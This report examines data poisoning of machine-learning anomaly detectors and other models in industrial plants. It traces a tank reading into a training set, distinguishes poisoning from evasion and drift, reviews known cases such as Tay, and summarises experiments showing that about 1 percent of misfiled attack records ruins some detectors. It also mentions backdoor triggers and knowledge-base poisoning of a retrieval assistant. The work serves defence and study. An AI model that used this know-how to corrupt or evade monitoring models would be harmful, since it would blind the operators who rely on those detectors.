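# Data poisoning in smart industrial systems: open data pipelines, distributed components and defences

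## Smart industrial systems and how their data becomes training data

A smart industrial system is a factory, utility or power grid whose operators use machine learning to help run it. The machine learning is added to a cyber-physical system, in which computers measure and control a physical process. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. Plants have had OT for decades, but the smart part came later. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala et al., 2026) describes it as a combination of AI models, networked sensors on the machines, and computing power spread between the plant floor and remote data centres.

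The models learn from records of how the plant behaved, so anyone who can change those records may be able to change what a model learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning when it is deliberate. Many people and machines can change the records, which is easiest to see by following a single measurement from a water tank into a training set.

### One reading from a water tank

A simple industrial system might have a tank of raw water with a level sensor, a pump that draws water out, and a small industrial computer that switches the pump on and off. The first tank in SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, has a similar setup, with a level sensor named LIT-101 and a pump named P-101, according to the equipment list published with the testbed's data in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017).

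In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this arrangement a control loop. The sensor sends a measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the target value, and sends a command to an actuator, which is any device that acts on the process. In this case, the actuator is the pump. The level then changes and the loop starts again.

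Suppose that at noon the sensor reports 612 mm. That reading may already be wrong. A technician may have calibrated the sensor badly, so that its readings are wrong every day until somebody notices. Or an attacker may have tampered with the sensor or its connection. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that sensors are often scattered over a large area while the controller sits in a guarded building, so the sensor is the more realistic target. A false value introduced at the sensor also spreads furthest, because the controller and any downstream monitoring software both receive it and have nothing to compare it with.

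The reading next goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), which turns the sensor's signal into a value and runs the program that decides what the pump does. Engineers write that program and load it from an engineering workstation, so whoever controls the workstation can change how the PLC treats the reading. The test scenarios NIST staged in a manufacturing laboratory include unauthorised changes to PLC logic, manipulated sensor data and altered historian records.

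The PLC passes the value to the supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which displays it on an operator's screen. Operators rarely type in a tank level, but they do change set points and controller parameters, which affects the data in a less obvious way. If an operator raises the target level from 600 to 800 mm, every later reading will be different, though still accurate.

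The historian, the server that stores a plant's past sensor readings and equipment states, then records the 612 with a time stamp. The software that feeds the historian can write to it, as can the server's administrators and any account with permission to edit old entries. In *Protecting Information and System Integrity in Industrial Control System Environments*, Powell, Pease and colleagues (2022) describe laboratory scenarios they ran for NIST, including one in which the connection to the historian came from the corporate network. They add that authorised users also degrade information, for instance by failing to record what they did.

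To train a large model, somebody usually copies readings out of the plant to an engineering database or a cloud service. The export script, the database's administrators, the cloud provider and perhaps the vendor building the model then have access to the data too. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber-defence agency wrote with eight partner agencies, asks plant owners to establish where their training data is stored, who can view or modify it, and how AI vendors use it, especially through remote, cloud or offshore access.

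Exporting data can also discard information about its quality. When Goh and colleagues exported SWaT's records from the historian, each record came with three extra columns headed "questionable", "annotated" and "substituted". The team judged these columns redundant and removed them before merging the files. That may have been harmless in a closely watched testbed, but anyone who downloads the merged file cannot see whether the historian had marked a value as doubtful or replaced.

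In the last step, engineers build the training set by joining several exports, discarding invalid rows, rescaling the numbers and attaching labels such as "normal" or "fault". *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo et al., 2026) lists what usually goes into this set, including historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' notes and automated preprocessing. A mistake in any of these can contaminate the result. For example, if the alarm log's clock is ten minutes off from the historian's, ten minutes of a real fault can be labelled "normal" even though nobody has attacked the system.

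### The Purdue levels and four common uses of models

Engineers often use the Purdue model to draw a plant's computers as a stack of numbered levels, with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. The table follows CISA's version but adds camera inspection and demand forecasting, which are not among CISA's examples. Their placement is a judgement about where such models usually fit.

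| Level | What is there | In the tank example | Typical use of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA, operator's screen | Early warning of equipment anomalies; visual quality inspection |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Predictive maintenance |
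| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning office, cloud database | Demand forecasting; anomaly detection on combined plant and office data |

An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. In the tank, for example, the level might keep rising while the inlet valve is shut. Predictive maintenance estimates when a machine will fail. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a model that predicted failures in industrial press machines up to a month ahead, using three years of data on electric current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature.

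Visual quality inspection uses cameras instead of process sensors. In another of their cases, a manufacturer of disposable gas lighters photographed its products on the line, and a neural network checked the images for surface cracks, misaligned parts and assembly defects. Training data of this kind consists of images and takes an entirely different route from the tank reading. For defect detection, someone normally has to label which images show a defect.

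Demand forecasting predicts how much water, power or product customers will want. *Security Challenges for Cloud or Fog computing-Based AI Applications* (Pakmehr, Aßmuth and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smart grid, where models learn from consumption, network load, electricity prices, renewable generation and weather forecasts. The weather forecasts come from outside the grid operator. In this example, the model runs on devices close to the grid's sensors, well below the business network, so the levels are only a rough guide to where a model sits.

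The levels of an industrial network help show which systems should communicate with each other. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine in the planning office cannot reach a PLC directly. These rules protect equipment such as pumps, but they protect training data less, because the data has to travel up through the levels to be used, and each level adds people and programs with permission to write to it.

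### Training, alarm thresholds and retraining

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. For an anomaly detector, the examples are often all normal, because plants have records of many ordinary days and very few attacks.

One popular design is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a compact summary and then tries to rebuild the input from the summary. After training on normal data it rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly. The detector that Kravchik and colleagues studied turns this into an alarm in two steps. At each moment *k* it takes the largest gap, over all the sensors and actuators *i*, between the rebuilt value *ŷ* and the observed value *y*:

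r_k = max_i |ŷ_{k,i} − y_{k,i}|

It raises an alarm only if r_k stays above a threshold τ throughout a window of W consecutive moments. Suppose the model expects 600 mm in the tank, the threshold is 40 mm and the window is ten seconds. (Real systems usually rescale the readings first, so the threshold would not be in millimetres.) A reading of 612 mm passes. A reading of 700 mm sets off the alarm if it lasts ten seconds, but passes if it lasts only one, since it may be electrical noise. Whoever chooses τ and W has to weigh the false alarms from a low threshold against the real trouble missed by a high one, and accept that a longer window filters out brief spikes but delays the warning.

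This detector treats whatever its training file contained as normal and has no separate definition of an attack, so the file's history matters a great deal.

A plant's normal behaviour also changes over time as pumps wear, filters clog and operators raise set points. Engineers call real change of this kind concept drift when it makes an older model less accurate. The effect can be severe. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment on two recordings made at different times on the same testbed, in which a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one. The researchers who ran the experiment fixed this by retraining the detector on recent data. Kravchik and colleagues also mention a model of an industrial boiler that engineers had to retrain because the way workers fed the boiler was not standardised. A plant that retrains regularly keeps the whole route from sensor to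 training set open for as long as it uses the model.

### Measuring a detector: F1-score and false-negative rate

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 readings from the tank, 100 of them recorded during attacks. A detector flags 90 readings, of which 80 are from attacks and 10 are false alarms, so it misses 20 attack readings.

The false-negative rate is the share of attack readings that the detector misses: 20 out of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of attack readings caught, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The F1-score combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

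F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

Accuracy alone would be a poor substitute, because a detector that never raises an alarm would detect nothing and still classify 900 of these 1,000 readings correctly, for an accuracy of 90%.

Neither the false-negative rate nor the F1-score is enough on its own to judge a detector. Lowering the threshold until the detector flags 300 readings, 95 of them from attacks, cuts the false-negative rate to 5%, but it also cuts the F1-score to 0.475 because operators now face 205 false alarms. Ozbek and colleagues found a more extreme case on SWaT data. One detector caught 92% of attack readings, but its precision was 0.11, or about eight false alarms for every true one, and its F1-score was 0.20. They excluded it from their comparison. Two of the detectors they kept had nearly equal F1-scores on clean data, 0.876 and 0.874, yet one missed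 14% of attack readings and the other 20%.

### The SWaT testbed and its data

Much of the experimental evidence about poisoned industrial models comes from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about 19 litres of treated water a minute. The water passes through six stages, each controlled by a PLC: intake and storage of raw water, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration through fine membranes, chlorine removal with ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis, and storage for distribution.

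In December 2015 Goh and colleagues ran the plant continuously for 11 days and logged 51 variables once a second, producing 946,722 records. *DAICS* (2020), a paper on an attack detector, classes the variables as 25 sensor readings and 26 actuator states. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the remaining four, the researchers launched 36 attacks, 26 of which targeted one device each. In one attack, they shut off pump P-101 and held the reading of LIT-101 at 700 mm for 12 minutes, trying to make the tank overflow unnoticed. The level took nearly two hours to settle afterwards.

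The attacks recorded in SWaT were false data injections, which sent false measurements to a running control system. They did not alter a training set. Researchers who study poisoning on SWaT tamper with copies of the recording afterwards.

iTrust's page for the benchmark dataset, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41 attacks, while the paper lists 36, and later studies use both figures. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020), which uses the figure of 41, found that 18 of them had no observable effect on the process. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), one attack lasted 598 minutes, and none of the others reached 30. At one reading a second, that attack supplies 35,880 readings, about two-thirds of the 54,621 attack readings in the data that Ozbek and colleagues used. A detector could catch that one attack, miss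 all the others, and still report a false-negative rate of only 34%.

Even the week of normal operation included some abnormal data. iTrust explains that the recording began while the plant was still emptying a storage tank for maintenance, so for the first 30 minutes the level at LIT-101 changes although the data shows no water flowing in or out. In 2018 iTrust issued a second version without those 30 minutes. Anyone who trained a detector on the first version used a small amount of data that presented a tank draining with no recorded outflow as normal.

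Researchers continue to use SWaT regardless, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) ranks it among the most widely used datasets in the field. Public recordings of a real process with labelled attacks are scarce. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, makes the harshest criticism. It calls the data "nearly useless" for showing that a detector can recognise a particular kind of attack, because the team never repeated an attack. The data can be used to compare detectors on the same recording before and after somebody corrupts their training data, but not to estimate how often the same corruption would succeed at another plant.

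## What counts as data poisoning, and the record of real cases

Data poisoning means deliberately changing the data a model learns from in order to change how the finished model behaves. Wrong values caused by a failing sensor or a careless export are not poisoning, but an engineer who finds wrong values in a training file can rarely tell the cause from the values alone.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which several sites train one shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. A compromised site can send a harmful update without altering any stored record, so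 a plant that trains this way has to protect its updates as well as its data.

The entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is a little broader and covers adding, removing or modifying data, altering labels, and manipulating how data is collected. Removal is easy to overlook because it adds no false values. If someone deletes every record of a bearing failure from a maintenance archive, a model trained on the rest will never learn what a failing bearing looks like.

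Data poisoning predates smart factories. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In *Industry 4.0 Intelligence under Attack*, Terziyan, Golovianko and Gryshko (2018) warned that factories' growing reliance on learned models exposed them to the same problem.

### General, targeted and backdoor poisoning

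Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by the attacker's goal. One type, availability poisoning, makes a model worse at nearly everything, until it is useless. In an early demonstration in 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from ordinary emails, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Similarly, a poisoned anomaly detector on a water tank would raise alarms all day. Operators and anyone who measured the detector's precision and recall would notice, which is why Vassilev and colleagues regard this type as usually detectable.

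Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer in a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone, which makes it much harder to spot. The detector from the previous section caught 80 of 100 attack readings, for an F1-score of 0.84. If five of those 80 readings came from one brief event and an attacker made the detector miss all five, it would catch 75 and its F1-score would fall to 0.81, a drop that an engineer could easily put down to chance. If the test set did not include that event, the score would not change.

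Backdoor poisoning trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern, known as a trigger. In the first attack of this kind, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. Controlling both is hard for someone attacking a tank's level sensor, but easier when the model inspects parts with a camera, because whoever makes the part decides what the camera records.

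These categories do not fit industrial systems perfectly. Vassilev and colleagues class the poisoning of industrial attack detectors as availability poisoning, although the attacker in their example wants real attacks on certain sensors to go undetected. If the detector still works on all the other sensors, this looks more like targeted poisoning. The label matters because a plant that expects the detector to fail broadly will watch its overall score, which may barely change.

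### Evasion, faults and drift

Several other problems produce similar symptoms. The table shows how they differ, using the water tank from the previous section, whose normal level is about 600 mm.

| Problem | What happens | Deliberate? | In the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone changes training data to change the model | Yes | Someone relabels recordings of an overflow as "normal" before training |
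| Evasion | Someone crafts inputs to deceive a model that is already trained | Yes | An attacker keeps false readings just inside the alarm threshold |
| False data injection | Someone sends false measurements to a monitoring or control system | Yes | An attacker holds the reading at 700 mm whatever the real level is |
| Sensor fault | An instrument misreports | No | Dirt adds 30 mm to every reading |
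| Accidental contamination | Wrong or mislabelled records get into the training data | No | A clock error labels ten minutes of a fault as "normal" |
| Concept drift | The process itself changes and an older model becomes less accurate | No | Operators raise the target level to 800 mm |

*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 studies, distinguishes poisoning, which happens before a model is trained, from evasion, which happens after it is in use. This works well for a model trained once, but in a plant that retrains its models, a single reading can fall into both categories. A false level reading sent to the controller on Monday is a false data injection. If the historian stores that reading and the detector retrains on it on Friday, it becomes contamination. If the attacker was counting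 on the retraining, it was poisoning from the start.

Concept drift is the only entry in the table where the data is correct and the model is out of date. A plant that removes every unusual reading from its training set will keep out some bad data, but it will also prevent its models from learning that the target level is now 800 mm.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an attacker freezes a tank's level reading for 12 minutes to cause an overflow. Nobody labels the episode as an attack, and two years later an engineer trains an anomaly detector on the archived data. The detector learns from the attack as if it were normal operation. The attacker acted deliberately and the training data is wrong, but this is contamination from a false data injection rather than poisoning, because the attacker wanted an overflow and had no interest in a future model. The same records would count as poisoning if the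 attacker had staged the episode so that a later detector would accept it.

**A dirty sensor.** Deposits build up on a level sensor, and its readings rise by half a millimetre a day. After six months they are about 90 mm too high, well past the 40 mm alarm threshold in the earlier example. But if the detector is retrained every month, the readings change by only 15 mm between retrainings, and it may adjust to the error. This is a sensor fault that turns into accidental contamination. On a chart it looks like concept drift, but it isn't, because the water level never changed. It also looks like an attack in which someone shifts the readings slowly enough for a retrained detector to follow.

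A supplier that sends measurements with each batch of parts may deliberately alter the bad ones to fall within tolerance so that the batch passes. If the customer trains a quality model on those measurements, the false values enter its training data. This is poisoning if the supplier knew about the model and wanted it to accept similar parts in future. A supplier that only wanted the current batch accepted has committed fraud and contaminated the model by accident. If the customer feeds the false measurements to a model that is already trained, the supplier is practising evasion, so one forged certificate could be fraud, poisoning and evasion at once.

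**A false document that an assistant retrieves.** Some plants may give technicians an AI assistant that answers questions using maintenance documents it retrieves, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an attacker adds a document with the wrong bearing clearance and the assistant repeats it. The model never trained on the document, so this falls outside the definition. Vassilev and colleagues classify "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection, their term for attacks through outside material that a model reads while in use. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses a wider definition of data poisoning that includes manipulated knowledge repositories.

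The narrower definition is more useful here because the two problems need different repairs. Deleting the false document stops the assistant from retrieving it, but deleting a poisoned training record does not change a model that has already learned from it. MITRE warns that the resulting behaviour may persist after the data is removed. The engineers would have to find the bad records and retrain the model.

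Whether the archive, sensor and supplier cases count as data poisoning depends on intent, which is what plant staff are least able to observe. Engineers can usually put off that question, because they have to find the bad records and correct the model whoever was responsible. They can work out afterwards whether to clean a sensor, fix an export script or drop a supplier.

### What poisoning would do to each use of a model

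The consequences depend on what the plant uses the model for. The examples in this table are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Use | General degradation | A chosen case | A backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Constant false alarms, or attacks missed across the plant | One kind of attack passes as normal | The detector stays silent when a preset pattern appears |
| Predictive maintenance | Wear missed on some machines, needless repairs on others | Wear on one machine goes unreported | A preset signal makes a worn machine look healthy |
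| Visual inspection | Defects passed and good parts scrapped | One type of crack passes | Any part with a certain mark passes |
| Demand forecasting | Forecasts wrong on most days | Forecasts wrong for one district or holiday | A preset combination of inputs produces a false forecast |

MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* describes how an attacker can poison an anomaly detector's training so that it treats hostile behaviour as normal or flags harmless patterns instead. A detector that has learned to ignore an attack does no damage until someone carries out that attack, so both the poisoning and the attack have to succeed. A poisoned predictive-maintenance model can cause damage without a further attack, because a pump keeps wearing out if the model misses the wear.

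Plants would also discover some errors sooner than others. A plant can check a forecast of tomorrow's demand against the real figure tomorrow. A defective part may reach a customer before anyone finds the crack, and if a maintenance model predicts failures a month ahead, it may take a month or more to find out that it was wrong.

None of these symptoms clearly indicates an attack. In *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023) list mistaken maintenance predictions, and the wasted repairs that follow, as ordinary risks of careless AI development. They also list wrong conclusions from models that nobody retrained. An engineer who sees a bad prediction would reasonably suspect careless development or an outdated model before sabotage.

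### The public record

There appears to be no confirmed public case of poisoned industrial training data. The few confirmed cases of data poisoning come from chatbots, email and malware detection.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They document three cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after its release, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. The third case involved VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyses suspicious files. Somebody submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware, malware that holds a victim's data or systems to ransom, so that the family would be misclassified.

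According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers in the VirusTotal case noticed that all the samples had the same compilation timestamp, which helped expose the scheme. Further investigation showed that someone had used a tool to generate the variants. Some of the files did not run, but their contents still led classifiers to label them as part of the ransomware family.

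Vassilev and colleagues point out that all three systems kept updating on new data after their release. Many industrial models do the same. Anyone could message Tay or email a Gmail user, but strangers cannot normally write data to a plant's historian.

Hershkovitz takes a much stronger view, calling data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but the four prominent real-world cases presented are weaker evidence than that description suggests. One is Tay again. Another, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, is labelled a research study in its own heading. The third, about Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of images, appears to come from the same line of research that PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, marks as an exercise. The last concerns the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed manipulated content in sources such as Wikipedia, where AI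 developers may later collect it. Tay, now ten years old, is therefore still the clearest example of hostile data changing a working model.

Labels can mislead in incident databases too. MITRE marks each ATLAS case study as an "incident" or an "exercise" and grades the maturity of each technique. ATLAS recently added a filter for these grades (Cunningham, 2026). Training data poisoning is graded "Realized", while other techniques are graded "Feasible" or "Demonstrated". "Realized" suggests that somebody has used the technique in a real attack, which fits the cases above, but the grade covers AI systems of every kind and is not evidence about factories or grids. The security company Trend Micro describes one of its contributions to ATLAS as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a cloud-hosted model, although the case describes how an attacker could poison a model by compromising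 its supply chain.

Writers on industrial security cite attacks that did not involve data poisoning to show that the danger is real. Kim and colleagues support their statement that the risks to AI "are no longer theoretical" with an espionage campaign, reported in November 2025, in which attackers misused Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations. Chigullapally and colleagues cite three serious attacks on industry: Stuxnet, which manipulated the controllers of uranium centrifuges; Triton, which attacked industrial safety systems; and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast.

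Surveys of practitioners add only a little to the record of real cases. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found practitioners poorly equipped to detect and respond to attacks on their machine learning systems. The study shows how prepared these organisations were but does not measure how often industrial plants are attacked.

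### Rare or unnoticed?

The simplest explanation for the thin record is that hardly anyone poisons industrial models, because attackers have easier options. Stuxnet and the Colonial Pipeline attack did their damage without corrupting a model, and an attacker who can already write to a plant's historian may well be able to attack the plant more directly.

Recorded cases of evasion, in which attackers fool a finished model, support the same conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which found that real attackers relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. Few criminals will bother to corrupt a model's training if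 crude methods work on the finished model.

However, the known cases were probably the easiest to notice. Tay failed in public within a day, and millions of emails are hard to miss. A targeted attack on a maintenance model would barely change its overall scores, and when the machine broke down, the engineers would probably blame the sensor or the model. Even if they found the tampering, the company might have no duty to publish it and good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Hershkovitz adds that poisoning can lie dormant until a crisis or a particular trigger sets it off, so some attacks may not have had any visible effect yet.

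The first explanation seems more likely to be the main reason so few cases are on record, because it assumes only that attackers prefer easy methods. A few undiscovered cases may still exist, but the record is too thin to estimate how many. The record is also a poor guide to the future, since attackers' preferences could change as plants let models make more decisions.

### The argument for exposure

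Without incidents to count, the case for worrying about poisoned industrial data rests on how plants collect and use it. The argument has five premises:

1. **Volume prevents inspection.** Plants collect more training data than people can check. Even the small SWaT testbed produced roughly 48 million individual values in 11 days.
2. **Openness lets outsiders write.** Some of the data comes from suppliers, contractors, weather services and other parties that the plant does not control.
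3. **Distribution multiplies the writers.** When sensors, local computers, cloud services and several sites all contribute, more people and machines can change what a model learns.
4. **Models learn from what arrives.** A model has no independent knowledge of the plant with which to reject a false record.
5. **Plants cannot readily authenticate their inputs.** Chigullapally and colleagues note that many supervisory systems date from a time when plants were isolated, and lack protections such as encryption. Many newer connected devices ship with default passwords.

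If all five are true, someone the operators have no reason to trust could change what the plant's models learn, and the operators might not find out.

Vassilev and colleagues make a similar argument about large language models, whose developers collect text from so many websites that attackers have many places to target. It is less clear that the argument applies to a plant. Software can check data that people cannot, engineers can filter data before it reaches a model, and a larger archive may dilute whatever an attacker adds. A supplier who can send in its own measurements cannot necessarily alter anyone else's. Extra sensors and sites give an attacker more ways in, but they also give engineers more readings to compare. Authentication would settle less than the fifth premise implies, because a dirty sensor can send an authentic reading that is 90 mm too high.

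## Large training archives and how little bad data is needed

Industrial plants collect more data than people can check. Petrobras, Brazil's largest oil company, publishes a collection of oil-well recordings for training fault detectors. Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues (2025), in *3W Dataset 2.0.0*, explain that the real recordings came from the company's plant information systems, with 27 variables logged once a second. At that rate, one well can produce 2.3 million values a day. Someone checking one value a second for eight hours a day would need 81 working days to check one day's data. Jagatheesaperumal, Rahouti and colleagues (2021), in *The Duo of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data for Industry 4.0*, likewise describe factories whose operational data people can no longer interpret unaided.

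Scripts therefore do most of the exporting and labelling of readings. According to *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), verified labels in industrial data come from sources such as maintenance orders and logs of alarm trips and emergency shut-offs. Operators do not produce them by scanning millions of raw readings. If the labelling script treats everything else as normal, an attack that trips no alarm and leads to no repair will enter the archive as normal operation.

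People check some parts of an archive. Experts labelled the Petrobras recordings, but they labelled whole stretches of time and marked a well's condition as "unknown" when they could not determine it. The team also deliberately left frozen readings, missing variables and outliers in the data so that developers would have to handle them. Other developers assume that their training data contains no anomalies. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) says this assumption is common and often wrong, and that security teams rarely know what share of their data is bad.

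### The dilution argument

A large archive could still be safe if its size diluted the effect of whatever an attacker added. Suppose a tank's level averages 600 mm over 10,000 records, and an attacker adds five false records of 700 mm. The average rises by 0.05 mm. With ten million records, the same five would raise it by 0.00005 mm.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this argument for a detector that stores the average of its past data and raises an alarm when a new record lies farther than a distance *r* from it. Suppose an attacker can only add records, and each one has to pass as normal. If the detector has already stored *n* records, each new one can move the average by at most about *r/n*. A detector that keeps everything becomes harder to move as *n* grows. To shift its average by *D* times *r*, the attacker would need roughly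 this many records:

k ≈ n(e^D − 1)

Shifting the average of 10,000 records by three times *r* would take about 191,000 poisoned records. Kloft and Laskov credit this exponential growth to earlier researchers and show that it depends on the detector never discarding data. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of records, as a plant might when it retrains on recent data, the number of poisoned records needed grows in proportion to the shift (k ≈ nD), and 30,000 would be enough. Capping the attacker's share of the incoming data restores much of the protection, because it limits how far the average can move.

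Dilution also helps against general damage in much larger models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

The exponent *a* varied with model size and training time, but for any positive *a*, more clean data means less damage. If *a* were 1, ten times as much clean data would cut the damage to about a tenth.

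Both results describe a model's overall behaviour, but an attacker who wants one kind of attack to go unnoticed does not need to change it.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published a test of how much bad data it takes to damage an anomaly detector. They trained 11 detectors on normal records from SWaT, each holding 44 variables, and contaminated the training data in three ways:

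- They added randomly chosen attack records and filed them as normal (random injection).
- They added the attack records closest to the average normal record (similarity-targeted injection).
- They added small random errors to some of the normal records, without changing the number of records (feature noise).

Contamination was 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of the clean training data. The team ran every combination with three random seeds, which changed how they split the data, which records they contaminated and how each model started its training. This came to 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. For most of the detectors, the clean training data held about 277,000 records, so 1 percent was about 2,770 records, or 46 minutes of plant operation at one record a second.

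After each training run, the team set the detector's alarm threshold on clean, labelled data and tested the detector on other clean data. This isolates the effect of the bad training records, but it probably overstates how well the detectors would perform in practice, because a plant whose archive contains misfiled attacks would probably use the same archive to choose its threshold.

These detectors treat everything in their training data as normal, so training on misfiled attack records makes them accept attacks. *IMPACT* (2026) describes the same effect in other time-series anomaly detectors. They got steadily worse as contamination rose from 2 to 10 percent, and they missed anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones.

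Correct labels give some protection. *ADBench* (2022) compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets. Repeating the anomalies in the data six times cut a standard detection score by a median of 16% for methods that learn without labels. Scores for methods trained on fully labelled data barely changed, and fell by only about 2% when 5% of the labels were wrong.

The table lists the SWaT detectors by their F1-score on clean data, with the largest fall that Ozbek and colleagues measured for each.

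| Detector | How it judges a record | Clean F1 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded its surroundings are, compared with those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to its 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
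| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Error after reducing it to the data's main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based score | How rare each variable's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
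| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre computed without the most extreme records | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage, and 1 percent was enough to sharply lower the scores of four detectors. The local outlier factor's score fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, the sequence autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440, nearest neighbours' from 0.848 to 0.335, and angle-based detection's from 0.874 to 0.305. The ordinary autoencoder's score declined more gradually and reached 0.566 at 10 percent.

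In their worst conditions, the local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and angle-based detection scored between 0.20 and 0.22. About 12% of the test records came from attacks, so a detector that flagged every record would have scored 0.22.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low contamination levels, although the local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and angle-based detection failed badly at 10 percent. An attack record can be close to the plant's overall average without being close to the records that a particular detector uses for comparison. The sequence autoencoder held up fairly well at up to 5 percent contamination. The team chose the autoencoder's final settings partly based on its performance under this kind of contamination, which may have helped.

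Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was very small, with a standard deviation equal to 15% of each variable's own. For a tank whose level normally had a standard deviation of 40 mm, a typical error would be about 6 mm. The errors were also random, so they tended to cancel out, whereas a dirty sensor shifts every reading in the same direction.

### Local and aggregate scoring

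Contamination often did the most damage to the detectors that performed best on clean data. This seems to be mainly because detectors differ in how much of the training data they use to judge a single record.

The nearest-neighbour detector judges each reading against only a few training records. Suppose the tank's normal readings run from 560 to 640 mm. A reading of 700 mm is at least 60 mm from its fifth-nearest training record, so it looks abnormal. If the training data also contains five misfiled records near 700 mm, that distance falls to almost zero and the reading looks normal. The result is the same whether the archive holds 10,000 other records or ten million, because only the five nearest records affect the distance. The local outlier factor and angle-based detection also rely on small neighbourhoods.

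Other detectors combine information from the whole dataset. Principal component analysis finds the main ways the variables rise and fall together, and stray records that make up 1 percent of the data usually have little influence on them. The histogram-based detector counts how many of each variable's values fall into each of ten ranges, and a few thousand extra records barely change the counts. The isolation forest builds 100 trees from 256 records each, so at 1 percent contamination a typical tree contains two or three attack records. The autoencoders probably fall in between because they learn from the whole dataset but are flexible enough to learn a small, unusual group within it.

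ADBench offers some independent support. It found the local outlier factor to be the best unsupervised method for anomalies that stand out from their immediate surroundings, but poor at finding anomalies that form clusters. An attack logged every second produces such a cluster.

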